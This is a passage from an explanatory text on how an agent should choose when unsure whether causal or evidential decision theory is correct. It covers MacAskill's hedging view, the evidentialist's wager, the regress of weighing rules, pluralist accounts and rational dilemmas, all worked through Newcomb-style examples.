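The threshold is higher if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1 million. With those preferences and a perfect predictor, the threshold is about 1%.

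He thinks our intuitions already follow the stakes. In one of his cases, the clear box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds the means to save a million children if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box. In another, the clear box can save a million children, and the opaque box can save another million and also holds the gum if the predictor expected one-boxing. He finds it obvious that she should take one box in the first case and both in the second. In a third case, the stakes are even:

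| Case | Gain from one-boxing under EDT | Gain from two-boxing under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, accuracy 0.99 | $979,000 | $1,000 | above 0.1% |
| Gum in the clear box | a million lives, less the gum | the gum | almost none |
| A million lives in the clear box | the gum | a million lives | almost complete certainty |
| $10 in the clear box, up to $20 in the other | $10 | $10 | above 50% |

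MacAskill was once a committed one-boxer but has almost no inclination to take one box in the last case. He begins to favour one-boxing only when the opaque box can hold twenty times as much as the clear one, which would fit a credence in EDT of about 5%. He concludes that intuitions about Newcomb's problem support only a small credence in EDT, though that is enough to justify one-boxing.

He explains the popular verdicts on the smoking lesion and the psychopath button in the same way. He estimates that the stakes favour EDT by only about ten to one in the first case, but by more than a hundred to one in the second. If the lesion made smokers burst into flames tomorrow, and the agent had only a whim to smoke, he thinks she should abstain.

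People might also favour two-boxing in the case with even stakes because they can't quite believe in a perfect predictor. EDT itself recommends taking both boxes there unless the predictor's accuracy is above 75%, so they could favour two-boxing without giving CDT any weight. MacAskill considers a similar worry about the cases with a million lives and replies that he would judge them the same way if ten thousand lives replaced the gum.

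Weighing the theories can recommend an option that every theory rejects. Suppose the agent faces both million-life cases at once. EDT recommends one box in each and CDT recommends both boxes in each, but she does best on average by taking one box in the first case and two in the second. MacAskill compares her to a doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. Each of two drugs cures one disease and kills a patient who has the other, while a third drug almost cures both. The doctor should give the third drug, although she knows one of the others would work better.

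### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. In their main example, the clear box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives than two-boxing under EDT and one fewer under CDT. If her credence in EDT is only 1%, however, she should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

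But she may not be the only one facing such a choice. The future could contain an enormous number of people, some of whom will reason as she does. If she takes one box, that is evidence that they will too and will find ten doses. Under EDT, these lives count in favour of one-boxing, but under CDT they make no difference because her choice doesn't cause theirs.

If she has a 1% credence in EDT, one-boxing becomes the better choice once these other people multiply the stakes under EDT by more than 11.25. If her one-boxing makes each of them only one percentage point more likely to one-box, about 1,025 people facing the same problem would be enough. For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

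The argument relies on several assumptions:

- She cares about people elsewhere as well as those she can affect. If she cares only about the patients in front of her, the other choices don't matter.
- She has some credence in EDT, or in another theory, such as FDT, that takes these correlations into account.
- She should hedge, which means following a theory she thinks is less likely to be right if enough is at stake under it.
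- We can compare the stakes under different theories.
- People who tend to choose as she does outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite.

If the people who choose the opposite of what the agent chooses outnumbered those who choose the same, EDT itself would recommend taking two boxes, because her doing so would be evidence that the larger group takes one. MacAskill and colleagues think she would need a special reason to believe that the first group is larger. But if the tickle defence works, her final choice may give her no further evidence about people like her.

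In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many copies of the agent, so any credence in EDT above zero could be enough to favor one-boxing. But the total number of lives saved would then be infinite whether the copies all take one box or two. To rank one-boxing higher, MacAskill and colleagues compare the expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. They admit that this method is seriously flawed because its ranking can change if the same people have the same lives in different places.

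The wager also relies on stakes that can keep growing, as do the reckless theories that favour tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Someone who thinks there is an upper limit to how much any number of lives can matter could accept hedging and still reject the wager, since adding more people would eventually barely raise the stakes.

### Comparing the stakes

The stakes under different moral theories are hard to compare because the theories disagree about what is valuable. A theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing have no obvious common unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that CDT and EDT don't have this problem. Both start from the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities they use, so we can measure the stakes under each in the same unit, such as lives or dollars.

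This solution doesn't work for every rival theory. Tournament decision theory, for example, doesn't give options an overall score to put into the weighted sum, so an agent who takes the theory seriously needs another way to include it.

One could also object that a common scale lets EDT swamp CDT, much as total utilitarianism can swamp average utilitarianism. If we set the scale so that the two utilitarian views agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the stakes in a world with a billion people are a billion times higher under the total view, so the average view hardly ever matters.

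MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlations lower the stakes under EDT. The agent can win money for a good charity, with $10,000 in the clear box and up to $20,000 in the opaque one. Her evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces the same problem with half the money, and each dollar he wins undoes the good done by one of hers. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing would normally be worth $9,600 more than two-boxing under EDT, but the twin reduces this difference to $4,800. Under CDT, two-boxing is still worth $10,000 more than one-boxing.

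The example shows that the scale doesn't guarantee higher stakes under EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so an altruist who accepts the wager will hardly ever act on CDT when the two theories disagree. A causalist may see that as a reason to doubt hedging.

### Why hedge at all?

MacAskill and colleagues give two examples against the view that an agent should do what the correct decision theory recommends, even if she doesn't know which theory that is.

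In the first case, the clear box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds $1 million or nothing. If the predictor is 99% accurate, each option is worth $990,000 under EDT, while taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more under CDT. Even someone who is 90% sure of EDT seems to have a good reason to take both boxes. But if EDT is correct, anyone who thinks this uncertainty shouldn't affect the choice has to say that the two options are equally good.

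In the second case, a book from the distant future proves which decision theory is correct, and the agent can pay $5 to read it before choosing whether to take one box of medicine or two. Buying the book seems sensible, but under either theory, she would do better to make the choice that theory recommends immediately and keep the $5. The purchase makes sense only if what she should do depends on her uncertainty about the theories.

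### The regress

The weighing rule is itself a decision theory, and the agent may be unsure about it too. She might think she should follow the theory she finds most probable. Someone 51% sure of CDT would then take both boxes, however much was at stake under EDT. The weighing rule also has a causal version, which uses her credence in each theory, and an evidential version, which uses her credence in each theory given that she takes the option.

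MacAskill describes a case in which the versions disagree. The clear box can save 1 million lives, and the opaque box can save 2 million or none. The agent, Sophie, starts out almost certain that the opaque box is full, but taking both boxes would be strong evidence that it is empty. One-boxing is therefore worth about 2 million lives under both EDT and CDT, while two-boxing is worth about 1 million under EDT and 3 million under CDT.

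Her credence in EDT is 51%. She also regards the choices of typical people as evidence about which theory is right, and she considers herself typical. If she takes both boxes, her credence in EDT will fall to 40%. In millions of lives, two-boxing is therefore worth

causal version: 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98

evidential version: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.20.

One-boxing is worth 2 in both versions, so the causal version recommends one box and the evidential version recommends two. People who follow the evidential version predictably save fewer lives in this case, and MacAskill takes this as some support for the causal approach in general. But if Sophie is unsure which version to use, she seems to need a third rule to choose between them, then a fourth, and so on.

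Sometimes the values converge at higher levels. Suppose an option is equally likely to yield $0 or $100. At every level, the agent is equally confident in two rules. One takes the average of the possible values, and the other takes the midpoint between that average and the lowest value. The first level gives $50 and $25. Applying the same rules to those two values gives $37.50 and $31.25, and further levels bring both towards $33.33. But if the second rule takes only the lowest value, the first rule's value falls towards $0 at higher levels, even if the agent has only a 1% credence in the second rule.

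In other cases, the recommendation never settles. In MacAskill's example, an agent must choose between options A and B but is unsure which of two rules to follow. The first maximizes the average value above the worst option, and the second maximizes the average square root of that value. At every level, the agent's credence is 18/23 in the first rule and 5/23 in the second. A is better by 1 under the first rule, and B is better by 4 under the second. At the next level, the first rule favours B, by 20/23 to 18/23, and the second favours A, by 18/23 to 10/23. Both rankings reverse again at the level after that. MacAskill accepts that in such cases there is no fact about which option is most rational.

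He doesn't think this discredits the whole approach. In most cases, the causal and evidential versions agree, so someone unsure only between those two knows what to do. He adds that if it is arbitrary to consider uncertainty about theories but not about the rules for weighing them, it is equally arbitrary for ordinary decision theories to consider only uncertainty about the world. MacAskill and colleagues are less confident, calling the regress a major challenge and assuming someone will find a solution.

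Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the regress can be stopped only by accepting that at least one principle applies to people whatever they believe about it. He gives this status to the enkratic principle, which requires, roughly, that people act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. Tarsney mainly discusses uncertainty about morality, where one can distinguish what is morally right from what is rational for someone unsure about morality. That distinction is harder to draw here, because CDT and EDT are already theories of rational choice. A causalist can therefore ask why the principle that applies regardless of belief shouldn't be CDT itself. Choosing CDT would leave someone who doubts it without usable advice, but the weighing rule has the same problem.

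### More than one standard

In 1993, Robert Nozick suggested weighting CDT and EDT by how much legitimate force each theory has, rather than by how likely each is to be the one correct theory. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained, and proposes using the agent's credences in the theories instead.

In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales defends a pluralism without weights. He argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT are each one way of making it precise. The word "tall" is indeterminate in the same way. If it could mean at least 180 cm or at least 185 cm, someone of 182 cm is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. Likewise, each option in Newcomb's problem is permissible under one theory and impermissible under the other, so neither option is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible.

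This doesn't help the agent choose between one box and two, though it implies that neither choice is definitely a mistake. It is more helpful when one theory is indifferent. With $980,000 in the clear box, taking both boxes is permissible under both theories, while taking one is permissible only under EDT, so she can safely take both. When she faces both million-life cases together, the view conflicts with MacAskill's, because the mixed choice he recommends is impermissible under both theories and so definitely impermissible.

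Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, favours a different kind of pluralism, on which options can be rational because they maximize one quantity in some decisions and another in others. Once such a theory specifies which quantity matters in which decision, it can give definite advice, but it is then a single rule covering all decisions, so any impossibility proof whose assumptions it meets applies to it. The same is true of the weighing rule. With a 1% credence in EDT, it recommends taking one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, which violates Briggs's unanimity condition.

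### Decisions with no rational option

Finally, some decisions may be rational dilemmas, in which every option is definitely irrational. Requiring ratifiability leads to dilemmas in cases like Death in Damascus, but the view could apply more widely. Just as someone who has made two promises may be able to keep either but not both, the principles of rational choice may make demands that an agent can meet separately but not together. Critics reply that rationality can't require what nobody in that situation could do.

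If a theory ranks a finite number of options completely and transitively, at least one option is at least as good as every other, and a theory that permits the best options will permit it. A dilemma, in which no option is permitted, therefore requires something else, such as a cycle of preferences, an endless series of better options, or a further test that every option fails.

This affects how much help the view can give. If both of Paul's options fail a test of ratifiability, a theory can still rank leaving the psychopath button alone as the lesser fault, and he may reasonably treat that as his answer. In Gallow's decision with three boxes, each box is worse than one of the others, so there is no lesser fault.

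An agent who only suspects that she is in a dilemma may be better off than one who is sure of it. MacAskill discusses a similar problem with moral nihilism, the view that no option is morally better than, worse than or as good as any other. If she has even a 1% credence in nihilism, a weighted sum that includes it is undefined. He suggests working out what each theory permits before combining the results. Everything is permissible if nihilism is true, so nihilism no longer affects the outcome. A theory that forbids every option equally could be handled in the same way, leaving her to act on the other theories she takes seriously.
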